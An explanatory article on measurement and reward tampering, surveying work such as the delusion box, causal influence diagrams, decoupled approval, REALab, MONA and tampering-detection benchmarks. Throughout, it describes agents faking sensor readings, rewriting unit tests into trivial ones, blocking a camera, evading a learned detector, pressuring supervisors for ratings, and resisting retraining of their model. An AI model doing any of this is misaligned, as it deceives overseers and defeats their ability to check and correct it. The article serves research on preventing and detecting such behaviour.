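# Measurement tampering: when an AI system corrupts the observations used to judge it

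## How an agent can gain by corrupting what it is judged on

Measurement tampering occurs when an AI system interferes with the measurements people use to judge its work, so that they all show success although the work has not succeeded. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from programming. Developers train a model to write code and reward it whenever the code passes its unit tests, which are short programs that check a function's answers on particular inputs. The model can earn the reward either by writing a correct function or by altering the tests so that they always pass.

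Developers rely on this kind of indirect evidence because they often cannot observe the outcome they care about. For example, a website owner can log how long visitors stay but cannot directly measure whether they left satisfied. Whenever the evidence can differ from the outcome, a system may be able to produce good evidence without achieving the outcome. The theory of why a system would do this predates today's language models and comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to collect as much reward as it can.

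At each time step t, the learning program, called the agent, takes an action A_t, the world moves from state S_t to the next state, and the agent receives a numerical reward R_t. A state is the complete condition of the agent's world, such as the position of the car and everything else on the road. The agent rarely receives the full state. It receives an observation O_t, such as a camera image or a GPS reading. The reward function is the procedure, usually a computer program, that turns information about the world into the reward. A standard agent follows the policy (a rule for choosing actions from what it has observed) with the highest expected sum of rewards.

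In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) question the textbook assumption that designers can attach a reward to every state so that collecting the most reward amounts to completing the task. They distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers had in mind, from the observed reward, which is the number the agent actually receives. The agent maximises only the observed reward, so if some action raises that number without completing the task, a sufficiently capable agent will take it.

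### Three failures that need different cures

Suppose designers want a robot to explore a building, and they reward it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) points out that the robot will soon find that turning in circles is optimal. The sensors register its motion correctly and the reward function computes what the designers wrote, but that function rewards something other than exploration. Researchers call this specification gaming.

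Reward-function tampering is a change to the function itself. Everitt and colleagues illustrate it with a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds towards a goal area. The reward is

R_t = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

where each Θ is an adjustable setting that stands at +1 or −1. The designers want +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. Unfortunately the settings sit on squares of the same grid, and an agent that steps on one flips it. The optimal standard agent gets both settings to +1 and then delivers rocks and diamonds alike. A less direct route leads to the same place: where people train the reward function by giving feedback, an agent can work on the people. A survey, *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), keeps these two apart as wireheading (rewriting the function's source code) and feedback tampering.

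Input tampering corrupts the information that the reward function receives but leaves the function itself unchanged. In a hypothetical case from Everitt and colleagues, a self-driving car discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at the destination, and it stops driving. Rewarding the car for arriving is sensible, so a more carefully written reward function would do little to solve this problem, although it would solve the circling robot's. Securing the program that computes the reward would not help either.

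These categories overlap. Everitt and colleagues first exclude gaming from reward tampering, but later describe input tampering as a kind of gaming in which a corrupted input fools the reward function. Their test throughout is whether the agent caused a change in the relationship between the facts that matter for the task and the information the function receives. An agent that merely enters a state to which the function assigns too much reward does not change that relationship.

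Most measurement tampering is a form of input tampering that meets two further conditions. There must be several measurements, and Roger and colleagues reserve the term for measurements robust enough that they would not all fail together by chance. The car with one faulty GPS receiver tampers with its input, but to count as measurement tampering it would also have to corrupt other measurements, such as those from the odometer and the passenger's phone. Whether an act counts as input tampering also depends on how the reward is written. Suppose a system that should keep a diamond in a vault fakes the sensor readings instead. It has gamed a bad specification if the written reward is +1 for the appearance of a diamond, but it has tampered with the inputs of a good one if the reward is +1 for an actual diamond. Roger and colleagues accept both descriptions of the same act.

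### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau consider what an agent would do if it could rewrite its own observations at will. They call the means of doing so a delusion box, which is formally a function d from observations to observations. The world produces an observation o, the box converts it to d(o), and the agent receives only d(o). The agent writes d as part of its action at every step, which consists of a program for the box and an ordinary action on the outside world. The box initially passes observations through unchanged, and the outside world has no access to the program.

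The agents in the argument are modeled on AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent that no real computer could run. Each agent weighs all the computable environments that fit its history and picks the action with the highest expected utility. Ring and Orseau compare four versions that differ in what counts as utility and how they weight the future.

For the reward-seeking agent, each observation includes a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent can program the box to replace that reward with a constant 1. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to there being a working box, and r the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P, because the agent gets 1 if the box exists and at least 0 if it doesn't. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), because the agent gets at most 1 if there is no box. Even with these bounds,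 which favor leaving the box alone, the agent expects more reward from using it whenever P exceeds 1/(2 − r).

Suppose, for illustration, that honest work brings an average reward r of 0.6 and that P is 0.8. The box is then worth at least 0.8, and honest work is worth at most 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.68, so the agent uses the box. It would do the same at any P above about 0.71. Below that threshold, the two bounds don't determine which option it prefers. Raising the reward for honest work raises the threshold, to about 0.91 if r is 0.9, but the threshold stays below 1 as long as r does. An agent that keeps exploring can become certain enough of the box to pass any such threshold, so a higher reward for honest work only postpones the switch.

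The goal-seeking agent gets utility once, when it reaches its goal, and the value halves with every step of delay. Its goal is defined over observations, so its utility function counts any sequence of observations that looks like success as success. The box can produce the shortest such sequence directly. If the fake sequence takes three steps and the real one takes six (invented numbers again), the agent switches to the box once P exceeds 2^(3−6), or one in eight. If the real sequence is as short as the fake one, the agent has no reason to switch under this argument.

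The prediction-seeking agent receives a utility of 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation. It keeps making errors when it observes a complicated world, but would make none if it observed only the output of a box programmed to emit a predictable sequence. Once the agent is confident that the box exists, it uses the box to block its observations of the world.

Ring and Orseau argue that the knowledge-seeking agent, by contrast, will not consistently use the delusion box, which leaves open occasional use. Its utility rises as its history rules out more of the environments it had considered possible. Observations it has scripted itself can confirm that its world contains a delusion box, but after that they rule out nothing, because any world could lie behind the box. To learn more, the agent must let real observations through. Ring and Orseau make this argument for a version of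 the agent that already has full knowledge of its environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) remarks that Ring and Orseau's arguments, though written formally, "are not complete proofs", and Ring and Orseau offer "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems. The reward-seeking case looks the most secure of the four, since it needs only the two bounds and a line of algebra. The prediction-seeking case depends on a looser claim, that the agent will become convinced of the box before it has learned to predict the world behind it. Hibbard finds the knowledge-seeking agent too specialised to help designers who want agents for many kinds of job. His own proposal computes utility from the agent's learned model of the world instead of its raw observations.

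The set-up also favors tampering, because the box gives the agent total control over its inputs and, at first, using it carries no risk. Ring and Orseau then remove that safety by letting the environment overwrite the agent's code. In the simplified case they work through, the optimal reward-seeking agent becomes indistinguishable from an agent whose only task is to survive, because its reward stays at 1 for as long as its code stays intact. It can protect its code well because it has to falsify only the reward and can leave the rest of its observation accurate. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents must overwrite what they observe, so they can no longer see their real environment.

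### Reading a causal influence diagram

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has a tool for tampering. A designer wants to know whether an agent in a planned system could gain by tampering, and Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to work this out.

Such a diagram is a graph with three kinds of node. Squares are the agent's decisions, diamonds are its rewards, and circles are everything else. A solid arrow means that the first node may causally affect the second. A dotted arrow into a square means that the agent knows the value of the node it comes from when it decides. The arrows never form a loop. Every node other than a decision has a probability distribution given the nodes that point to it, but the diagram shows only which nodes may depend on which.

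The diagram can be used to find an agent's instrumental goals. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its observed reward. On the graph, an agent can have an instrumental goal to influence a variable only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that variable, to a reward. If every chain from the variable to the reward passes through the agent's own later decisions, the only reason to influence the variable is to make it more informative, as when a robot wipes its lens. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) describes the method's advantage over an earlier approach with plain causal graphs, which had to add formal theorems to reach conclusions about incentives. Causal influence diagrams hold enough information for a reader to infer the incentives from the graph.

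To model input tampering, Everitt and colleagues write the observation as

O_t = O(S_t; Θ^O_t)

Here S_t represents the features of the world that matter for the task, and Θ^O_t describes how those features translate into an observation at time t. A clean lens and a lens with a picture stuck over it correspond to different values of Θ^O. The reward function computes the reward from the history of observations and actions. Designers can tolerate some changes in Θ^O, such as the change in view when a robot turns its head. Tampering means that the agent influences Θ^O to take a value outside the intended range.

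The definition is restricted to features that matter for the task, and the picture over the lens shows why. The picture changes the relationship between the image and the presence of real diamonds, but not the relationship between the image and the *whole* state of the world, because the camera still records whatever is in front of it. Under this definition, the intended range has to come from the designers' judgement and cannot be found by inspecting the equations.

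On the path A_1 → Θ^O_2 → O_2 → R_2, the agent's action at step 1 changes how the world translates into observations at step 2. This changes the step-2 observation, from which the reward function computes the reward. The designers intended the path A_1 → S_2 → O_2 → R_2, on which the action changes the world and the observation changes as a result. Both paths reach the reward through O_2, and the reward function has only the record of observations and actions to tell them apart.

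### Rocks, diamonds and taped-on pictures

A second version of the grid makes the gain concrete. There is one diamond and one rock to push about, and the agent's observation covers only the four tiles above and to the right of it. The reward function shares that observation and pays according to the number of diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. Two further tiles allow tampering. A visit to one adds a fake diamond to some tile of the agent's view, and a visit to the other adds a fake rock. Everitt and colleagues compare the fakes to little pictures taped to part of a camera lens, which move wherever the agent moves. An attempt to add a fifth removes them all. (Their text places the tampering tiles at the top of the grid and their drawing places them along the bottom. Nothing depends on it.)

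The honest agent takes one step up, pushes the diamond right into the goal area, and stops. The tampering agent visits the fake-diamond tile until all four tiles of its view show diamonds, then walks to the goal area. Everitt and colleagues identify this as the way to get the most observed reward. They do not give totals, but the layout implies that the honest agent earns at most 1 per time step, since the grid has only one real diamond. The tampering agent sees four fake diamonds, so it can earn up to 4 per time step when its view lies entirely on the goal area. Moving the real diamond cannot increase that reward, so the agent has no further reason to do it.

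Tampering takes longer to set up. Suppose, with invented step counts, that an honest agent starts earning reward after 2 steps and a tampering agent after 12. Over an episode of m steps, the honest agent earns m − 2 and the tampering agent earns 4 × (m − 12).

| Length of episode | Honest total | Tampered total |
|---|---|---|
| 15 steps | 13 | 12 |
| 16 steps | 14 | 16 |
| 50 steps | 48 | 152 |

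With these figures, the agent gains nothing by tampering if the episode is short enough. In longer episodes, the advantage of tampering grows with each additional step, which is a problem for anyone who wants to give agents long tasks.

Unlike the diagram, the arithmetic can show that an agent gains by tampering. An arrow means only that one variable can depend on another, not that it does. If a reward function gives the same reward for every observation, the path through Θ^O_2 is still on the graph, but the agent gains nothing by tampering. This is why Everitt and colleagues claim only that a standard agent *may* have an instrumental goal to tamper with its inputs. A diagram can rule out such a goal but cannot prove that one exists. Ruling it out also depends on the diagram being correct, since each missing arrow is an assumption about the world. If the designers have overlooked some way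 for the agent to reach the camera, they will wrongly conclude from the graph that the agent has no such goal.

Tampering also has a drawback that the totals leave out. The agent on the grid shares its observation with the reward function, so the four fake diamonds fill the agent's entire view too. This hardly matters on a tiny grid, where the agent can learn the way to the goal area. In a more complex world, it would need accurate observations to choose its next actions well. The graph includes this as a second path, from O_t through the next action A_t to the later reward R_{t+1}. The agent therefore has some reason to keep its observations accurate.

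An agent that shares a camera with its reward function has a reason not to tamper with it, because tampering could also deprive the agent of information. Everitt and colleagues note that this reason disappears if the reward function has its own camera, which makes the net incentive to tamper stronger. Overseers create the same arrangement when they use their own instruments. In one of the stories that Roger and colleagues had GPT-4 write for their benchmarks, an AI system with a profit target plans to show an auditor a forged version of its company's banking website. The forgery would mislead the auditor without depriving the AI system of any information about the account.

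## Designs that remove the incentive to tamper

On the grid of rocks and diamonds, the agent gains from fake diamonds because its reward depends only on its latest view of the goal area. Everitt and colleagues examine computing the reward instead from either the full record of the agent's actions and observations or the agent's beliefs about the world.

### Rewarding the full record

A history-based reward function takes every action and observation so far as its input. Suppose some deterministic policy reliably does the task. It prescribes exactly one action for each possible history, so a program can check each action in the record against it. If the function gives reward only while every action matches, the agent gets the most reward by following the policy, and so it does the task. Therefore, whenever such a policy exists, there is also a history-based reward function that avoids input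 tampering. On the grid, this function would give reward only for the honest agent's exact sequence of moves. An agent that visits the fake-diamond tile has departed from that sequence, so it gets no reward for the fakes.

This is of little practical help, because anyone who can write that function already has the policy and could install it directly. Designers use reinforcement learning because they want to recognise a finished task and leave the agent to find an efficient way of finishing it. A function that recognises success from the record must still separate reliable observations from corrupted ones, which was the original problem. The record also doesn't protect the function itself, since the function can't withhold reward once the agent has replaced it.

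### Rewarding beliefs

Hibbard's alternative is for artificial agents to evaluate the world from their beliefs about it, rather than directly from their observations. He illustrates this with his dogs, which were out of his sight as he wrote. He believed they were resting in the kitchen, and he judged their happiness from that belief. A film on television would have changed what he saw but not what he believed about the dogs.

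Everitt and colleagues apply this idea to an agent that plans with a model that predicts future observations from past observations and actions. The model summarises the relevant past in a belief state B_t. B_t might be a list of probabilities, one for each possible arrangement of the grid, or the internal state of a neural network. A belief-based reward function computes the reward from B_t, so an observation affects the reward only by changing the agent's beliefs.

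The agent's view of the grid is accurate at first, so the model can learn where the real diamond is. Fake diamonds may later fill the view, but the agent can still clear them away and see the real tiles. To predict what the agent would see after doing so, the model has to keep track of the real diamond behind the fakes. If the reward function counts diamonds in the goal area using the model's estimate of where the real diamond is, the fakes earn no reward and the agent has to move the real diamond.

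Problems arise when the predictive model changes. Suppose the world is in state 1 or state 2, and the model encodes 90% confidence in state 1 as (0.9, 0.1). After further training, it might encode the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). Although nothing in the world has changed, a reward function that favors a high first number would now encourage the opposite behavior, and the agent may undo its earlier work.

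An agent can plan around changes to its predictive model or ignore them. An agent that plans around them accounts for the fact that a later model will guide its later actions. It may therefore have an instrumental goal to preserve its current model, which could put it in conflict with developers who want to keep training the model. It could also let the model change and adjust the reward function to match. An agent that ignores the changes picks each action as if its current model would guide all the later ones. It has no instrumental goal to influence future models, because the total it is maximising does not depend on them. Both results assume that the reward function is fixed and that the predictive model affects the outside world only through the agent's actions.

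Even an agent that does not tamper with its model will do the task only if its beliefs represent the task. A belief state cannot contain more information than the record it summarises, and representing progress helps a model trained to predict observations only if some possible observation would reveal that progress. Designers can help by rewarding the agent only when success is clear, which gives it a reason to seek observations that show whether it has succeeded.

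The reward function must also assign the right reward to each of the agent's belief states. If it gives some states too much, the agent can collect reward by entering them, and specification gaming replaces input tampering. In Hibbard's design, the designer must describe in advance the objects that matter, such as particular people or buildings, and the agent fails if nothing in its learned model matches the description. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a neural network's internal states may be opaque to its designers, which makes it very hard to write a reward function over them.

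Everitt and Hutter instead propose an agent that uses the reward signal to learn what its designers value. To stop it from corrupting that signal, they allow an action only if the reward the agent expects to observe afterwards agrees with its beliefs about what is valuable. For example, a chess agent might be sure that a hacked sensor will report a win but have no reason to believe that its position on the board is winning. Because the two predictions disagree, the agent is not allowed to hack the sensor. Their proposal leaves open how to specify the agent's initial beliefs robustly.

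Belief-based rewards do not stop an agent from rewriting its reward function. To address this, Everitt and colleagues use current-reward-function optimisation, which they trace to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2007. At step k, the agent scores every future state it imagines with the reward function it has at step k, so it gains nothing directly by replacing the function later. Here too, the agent can plan around changes or ignore them. In one version of the grid, the settings at first reward rocks by mistake, and a user corrects them if the agent walks past. An agent that plans around changes avoids the user and gathers rocks, while one that ignores them walks past, receives the correction and gathers diamonds. The combined design uses belief-based rewards and ignores future changes to both the model and the reward function. Under assumptions that Everitt and colleagues consider reasonable,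 neither kind of reward tampering is an instrumental goal for this agent. They offer the design as a principle and leave practical algorithms for later work.

### Scoring an action the agent did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents a remedy that doesn't require access to the agent's beliefs and changes standard training algorithms only slightly. The agent learns from a supervisor's approval, a score δ(*s*, *a*) for how desirable action *a* is overall in state *s*, including its long-term consequences. Because the score already covers those consequences, the agent can be myopic, choosing each action for its own score and ignoring later scores.

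A myopic agent can still benefit from an action that corrupts the score for that same action. For example, an assistant that pressures its user into giving high ratings gets a high rating for doing so. The supervisor could prevent this by scoring every proposed action before the agent executes it, but would then have to be available at every step. Decoupled approval has a similar effect, but the agent doesn't have to wait for a score before acting. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It executes the first and asks for feedback on the second. Training uses the feedback only to make the second action more or less likely.

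Suppose that the executed action leads to a new state s′, and that tampering adds an amount c(s′) to the feedback. This amount depends on the state the agent has reached, but it is the same whichever action the agent asks about. The agent therefore receives δ(s, k) + c(s′). Policy-gradient training multiplies this score by ∇log π(k|s), the direction in which to adjust the policy so that k becomes more likely. The average adjustment is

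E[(δ(s, k) + c(s′)) ∇log π(k|s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k|s)] + E[c(s′)] × E[∇log π(k|s)]

The last term splits into a product because a and k are independent and c(s′) depends only on a. The second factor is zero because the action probabilities sum to 1. Any adjustment that makes some actions more likely makes others less likely, and on average the adjustments cancel. Only the term with the true approval remains. In ordinary training, k and a are the same action, so the last term does not split, and actions that raise the corruption become more likely.

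An invented example shows the same cancellation. The agent can work, which deserves a score of 1, or tamper, which deserves a score of 0 but adds 10 to any feedback that follows. It currently chooses each option half the time.

| Executed action | Feedback if asked about working | Feedback if asked about tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 0 |
| Tamper | 11 | 10 |
| Average | 6 | 5 |

An ordinary agent always receives feedback on the action it executed. It gets 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. With decoupling, the average feedback is 6 for working and 5 for tampering, so working keeps its true advantage of 1.

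The cancellation fails if tampering raises the feedback for tampering in particular. Suppose the agent persuades the supervisor that tampering is a good idea, which adds 20 to the feedback on tampering and nothing to the feedback on working. The averages are then 1 for working and 10 for tampering. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing and acknowledge that their assumption is too strong for many real settings. They suspect that decoupling still helps if the agent rarely tries such actions, but they have not proved it. The derivation also assumes that the supervisor's approval is accurate. The supervisor may find it harder to judge an action the agent did not take, because they have to imagine what would have followed.

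### Tests in REALab

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) introduced a simulated 3D world in which agents can physically tamper with their feedback. Ordinary simulators deliver the reward through a channel that the agent's actions cannot affect. In REALab, the feedback passes through a register made of two blocks, and the distance between them encodes its value. Moving one block corrupts the next reading, while moving the other corrupts that reading and every later one.

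Uesato and colleagues ran their main comparison on a task in which an agent collects apples. Small apples in a large room are worth 1 each. A large apple worth 10 lies behind a door that the agent unlocks by standing on a sensor. Taking this apple ends the episode, so the agent should collect the small ones first. A neural network that had learned the task from secure rewards acted as the supervisor and did not penalize tampering. The researchers counted an episode as tampered if the feedback the agent observed ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

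| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

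(Q-learning estimates a value for each action and favors the highest. Its decoupled version needs a correction for how often the agent asks about each action. Without the correction, it tampered in 19% of episodes.)

The standard agent ignored the apples and went to the registers, which it carried around. The agent with secure rewards had nothing to gain from the registers, so its 6% rate shows roughly how often an agent disturbs them by accident. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that rate.

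Most of the improvement over the standard agent came before decoupling, from myopic training on approval. This comparison somewhat favors the approval agents, because their approval came from a network that already knew how to do the task. The effect of decoupling is easier to isolate, since the agents with and without it received the same kind of approval. Without decoupling, the agents gathered apples until their route brought them close to a register, and then they tampered. Myopia would therefore protect much less in a task where the registers lie on the best route. Each method's results average only two training runs, although the approval agents' runs on this task differed by less than 3 percentage points in tampering. The results still suggest that decoupling can work outside the conditions of the proof, because Uesato and colleagues do not claim that REALab satisfies those conditions.

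The agent trained with a detector did no better than the standard agent. The detector was a neural network trained on labeled examples of tampering. When it flagged likely tampering, it reduced the reward and ended the episode. It flagged tampering in 98% of episodes when tested on a standard agent it had not encountered in training. But an agent trained against it learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered without being detected in 46% of episodes.

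### MONA and the blocked camera

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, aim at tampering that takes several steps to set up. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Instead of the sum of all expected rewards, a MONA agent maximises only

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer has to make this estimate without observing what the action leads to. Blocking a camera now in order to collect reward later gains the agent nothing unless the overseer already thinks that blocking the camera is a good idea. On a causal influence diagram, no path leads from the present action through a later state to a reward that the agent is maximising.

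Farquhar and colleagues tested this on a small grid, usually four squares by four, with two boxes and a hole in the bottom left corner. A camera points along the bottom row towards the hole. The agent receives 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for every step. The designers want only one box in the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both into the hole. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, so the step penalties total at most 0.5. The agent therefore earns at least 1.5 for two boxes and less than 1 for one, so an ordinary agent that plans far enough ahead will block the camera.

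The researchers simulated the overseer by computing a policy that pushes in one box and stops, then using the value of each state under that policy as the approval. They added random noise to imitate a less reliable overseer. They also varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised, from a single step (MONA) to the full episode (ordinary reinforcement learning).

With noiseless approval, the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended, while agents with a long enough horizon learned to block the camera. Farquhar and colleagues found the same contrast when they trained neural networks instead of computing the policies exactly. They also started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera, and the agent learned to stop blocking it. These experiments show that short-sighted training can remove the incentive to tamper. But the approval came from a policy that already did the task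 correctly, and a human overseer might not be able to supply approval that good for a harder task.

A second experiment used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and resembled the programming example that Roger and colleagues use to introduce measurement tampering. The model first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already sorted, and its code returned the input unchanged. The MONA model received the same feedback on each step, but the reward for the code did not influence how it learned to write tests. It scored lower on its own tests and higher on tests the researchers had held back.

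MONA does not protect against tampering that takes only one step. The model could still write code that looks up the expected answers to its tests, and an agent can still manipulate the overseer's approval of its current action. The approval agents without decoupling in REALab were similarly myopic, and they tampered whenever a register was within immediate reach. MONA also removes only the incentive that comes from training, so a system that has acquired other goals might tamper anyway.

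The protection also depends on keeping observed outcomes out of the approval. In a third experiment, an agent summarised loan applications and then decided on them. Farquhar and colleagues designed the task so that the applicant's nationality predicted the rewarded decision. They tried basing the approval of each summary on the decision a separate, fixed model made from it. The agent learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the separate model's decisions followed the hints.

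A MONA agent ignores later rewards, so it will generally collect less reward than an agent that optimises for them. It would lose nothing if the overseer's approval were ideal, but real overseers cannot foresee the value of every good plan, and the agent does not learn the plans they fail to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would have made such a move difficult or impossible to learn. On the camera grid, noisier approval meant the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, and a longer horizon made camera-blocking more likely. Some intermediate horizons gave good performance without blocking even when approval was very noisy, but designers of a real system would not know in advance how many steps its tampering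 would take. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and advised developers to try more monitoring first.

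## Detecting tampering from what the model knows

A monitor that checks only the measurements will miss successful tampering, but the AI system may have better information. To plan a forgery, it has to predict what its overseers will see, so the computation behind the forgery may differ from that behind honest work. Belief-based rewards use a model's beliefs to set an agent's goal, whereas detection methods look inside the model for signs of tampering.

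### The diamond in the vault

In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI alignment theory group, described a diamond in a vault watched by cameras. A model predicts very accurately what the cameras will show over the next hour. It sometimes predicts images of a diamond because the diamond will still be there, and sometimes because someone will tamper with the cameras or replace the diamond with a fake. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows in such cases, when its overseers cannot check the answer.

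Training the model to answer "Is the diamond there?" on cases where people know the answer does not favor honest answers. The model can do well by reporting either whether the diamond is there or what a person watching the cameras would believe, since the two agree on every case that people understand. Roger and colleagues expect that asking a language model would tend to produce the human belief, because its training text is full of what people think but contains no correct answers that only a superhuman observer could have given.

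### Why tampering may be an easier case

Roger and colleagues treat detecting measurement tampering as a special case of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), and they give two reasons why it may be easier than the general problem. First, failed tampering can leave evidence. If an AI system guarding a diamond hacks only one of two cameras, the recordings will contradict each other, whereas if it honestly tries to protect the diamond and fails, both cameras will show that the diamond is gone. Second, measurements can agree for different reasons. Cameras normally all show a diamond because there is one, but after successful tampering they all show one because the forgeries were designed to match. A model that predicts what the cameras show may therefore reach the same prediction through different internal computations in the two cases.

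Both arguments depend on having more than one yes-or-no measurement, although a single video recording can contain enough detail. They also depend on the difference existing inside the predictor as well as in the world. Roger and colleagues call their view speculative. Some kinds of tampering might leave no evidence even when they fail. Evidence of tampering is also ambiguous when an outsider attacks the sensors, because it could appear whether or not the AI system stopped the attack.

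Redwood Research argues for this narrower problem in *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*. Weak-to-strong generalisation is the attempt to train a strong model well using labels from a weaker supervisor. Researchers at OpenAI studied it by training large language models on labels from smaller ones. In the tampering case, the weak supervisor has measurements that would be sufficient if nobody interfered with them, so honest mistakes are not a concern. The OpenAI researchers hoped that a strong model's representation of the truth would stand out from its other representations, and some of their methods rewarded the model for being confident. Redwood objects that the model's representation of what humans think may stand out more than its representation of the truth. It considers tampering detection substantially more likely to work, though useful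 in fewer situations.

Redwood also concedes that it has no definition of measurement tampering precise enough to settle whether a dataset has the right structure. This makes the hypothesis hard to test, because when an experiment fails, the problem could be either the detector or the dataset.

It is also unclear how many important tasks allow measurements this robust. Roger and colleagues are optimistic, since overseers of an AI system running a power plant, for example, could check whether the plant really generates electricity or the system has hacked the meters. But they accept that alignment research might not break down into short-term results that people can judge. If so, even a perfect tampering detector would not reveal that an AI system was avoiding good research. The same problem arises whenever people can recognise success only at the end of a long project.

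### Four datasets and a Python vault

To test detectors, Roger and colleagues built four datasets of text. Each example describes a situation and comes with several measurements. In the trusted set, the measurements always match the outcome. This set represents the period when an AI system still imitates human demonstrations and people understand what it is doing. In the untrusted set, some examples are fake positives, in which every measurement shows success although the outcome they are meant to detect has not occurred. Detectors train on the text, the measurements and which set each example belongs to. The researchers use the true outcomes only for evaluation.

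| Dataset | Desired outcome | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A diamond is still in a simulated vault after some Python code runs | Three checks of the vault's contents |
| Generated stories | An AI system in a story written by GPT-4 meets its profit target | GPT-4's predictions of what an auditor would find in three inquiries |
| Text properties | A passage meets a condition that triggers three edits | Whether the edited passage appears to have each of three properties |
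| Function correctness | A function does what its description asks | Whether it passes each of 5 to 10 tests |

In the vault dataset, the vault is a Python object holding a list, which at first contains only the diamond. One block of code acts as a protector and another as a robber. The program then prints the highest shine in the vault, the highest hardness, and a text description of the contents. The measurements are positive if the shine is 5, the hardness is 5 and the description contains the word "Diamond".

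In one fake positive, the protector puts a rock as hard as a diamond at the front of the list. It also replaces the function that reports shine with one that always returns 5, and the function that describes the vault with one that always mentions a diamond. The robber then takes the diamond, which is the last item. Adding the rock alone would have fooled only the hardness check.

| What the code does | Shine | Hardness | Description | Diamond present? |
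|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robber takes nothing | + | + | + | Yes |
| Robber takes the diamond | − | − | − | No |
| Rock added, diamond taken | − | + | − | No |
| Rock added, both functions replaced, diamond taken | + | + | + | No |

The third row is the kind of evidence we would expect from the first structural argument. A detector can learn from such rows without anyone knowing the true outcome, and we can then test whether it recognises the fourth row.

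Each version of this dataset has 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted training examples. Of the untrusted ones, 10% are fake positives, 40% are real positives, 15% have mixed measurements, and the rest are negative on every measurement. The researchers generated all the code from templates they wrote, so no AI system did the tampering.

The researchers evaluate a detector by its Real vs Fake AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen real positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen fake positive. Suppose a detector gives two real positives scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two fake positives scores of 0.7 and 0.2. The real positive scores higher in three of the four possible pairs (all except 0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and an AUROC below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank fake positives above real ones.

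### How the detectors work

The method that did best overall is probing for evidence of tampering. It has five steps.

1. Fine-tune a language model on both sets to predict each measurement, and also to predict whether all of them will be positive. The result is the measurement predictor.
2. Freeze this model and record its embedding of each example, which is the list of numbers from which it predicts whether all the measurements will be positive.
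3. Label every trusted example as free of tampering, and every untrusted example with mixed measurements as tampered. Leave out the untrusted examples whose measurements all agree.
4. Train a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, to separate the two groups.
5. Apply the probe to untrusted examples in which every measurement is positive, and treat those that resemble the tampered group as suspect.

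Exclusion fine-tuning relies on the second structural argument. Roger and colleagues suppose that the predictor determines whether the diamond is present, looks separately for signs that each measurement has been tampered with, and combines the two. They continue to train its predictions of individual measurements on all the data, but when they train its prediction that all the measurements will be positive, they leave out the untrusted examples where all of them are. (One sentence in their main text states the exclusion the other way round, but their formula and appendix support this version.) That prediction is therefore never trained on an example where tampering has made every measurement positive. They hope it will come to depend on the diamond and not on the signs of tampering.

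The simplest baseline is to fine-tune a model on the trusted set alone, in the hope that it learns to recognise the outcome. A second baseline uses the measurement predictor unchanged, in case it is more confident about real positives than fake ones. Another method trains a new probe on the trusted set while keeping the predictor frozen. Dirtiness probing separates trusted positives from untrusted positives, on the theory that fakes look less like the trusted examples than real successes do. Probing after concept erasure first removes the direction in the embeddings that encodes whether all the measurements are positive, then trains a probe on the trusted set using the remaining information in the embeddings.

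### What the detectors found

Four techniques beat the baselines on the vault dataset, including probing for evidence (AUROC 0.93), dirtiness probing (0.91) and exclusion fine-tuning (0.89). A score of 0.93 means that, given one tampered and one untampered example, the detector ranks them the wrong way round about one time in fourteen. Roger and colleagues compare these scores with a ceiling, the performance of a probe trained on the true outcomes. They write in their results section that no technique comes close to the ceiling, but in their summary table and discussion that the best techniques almost match it.
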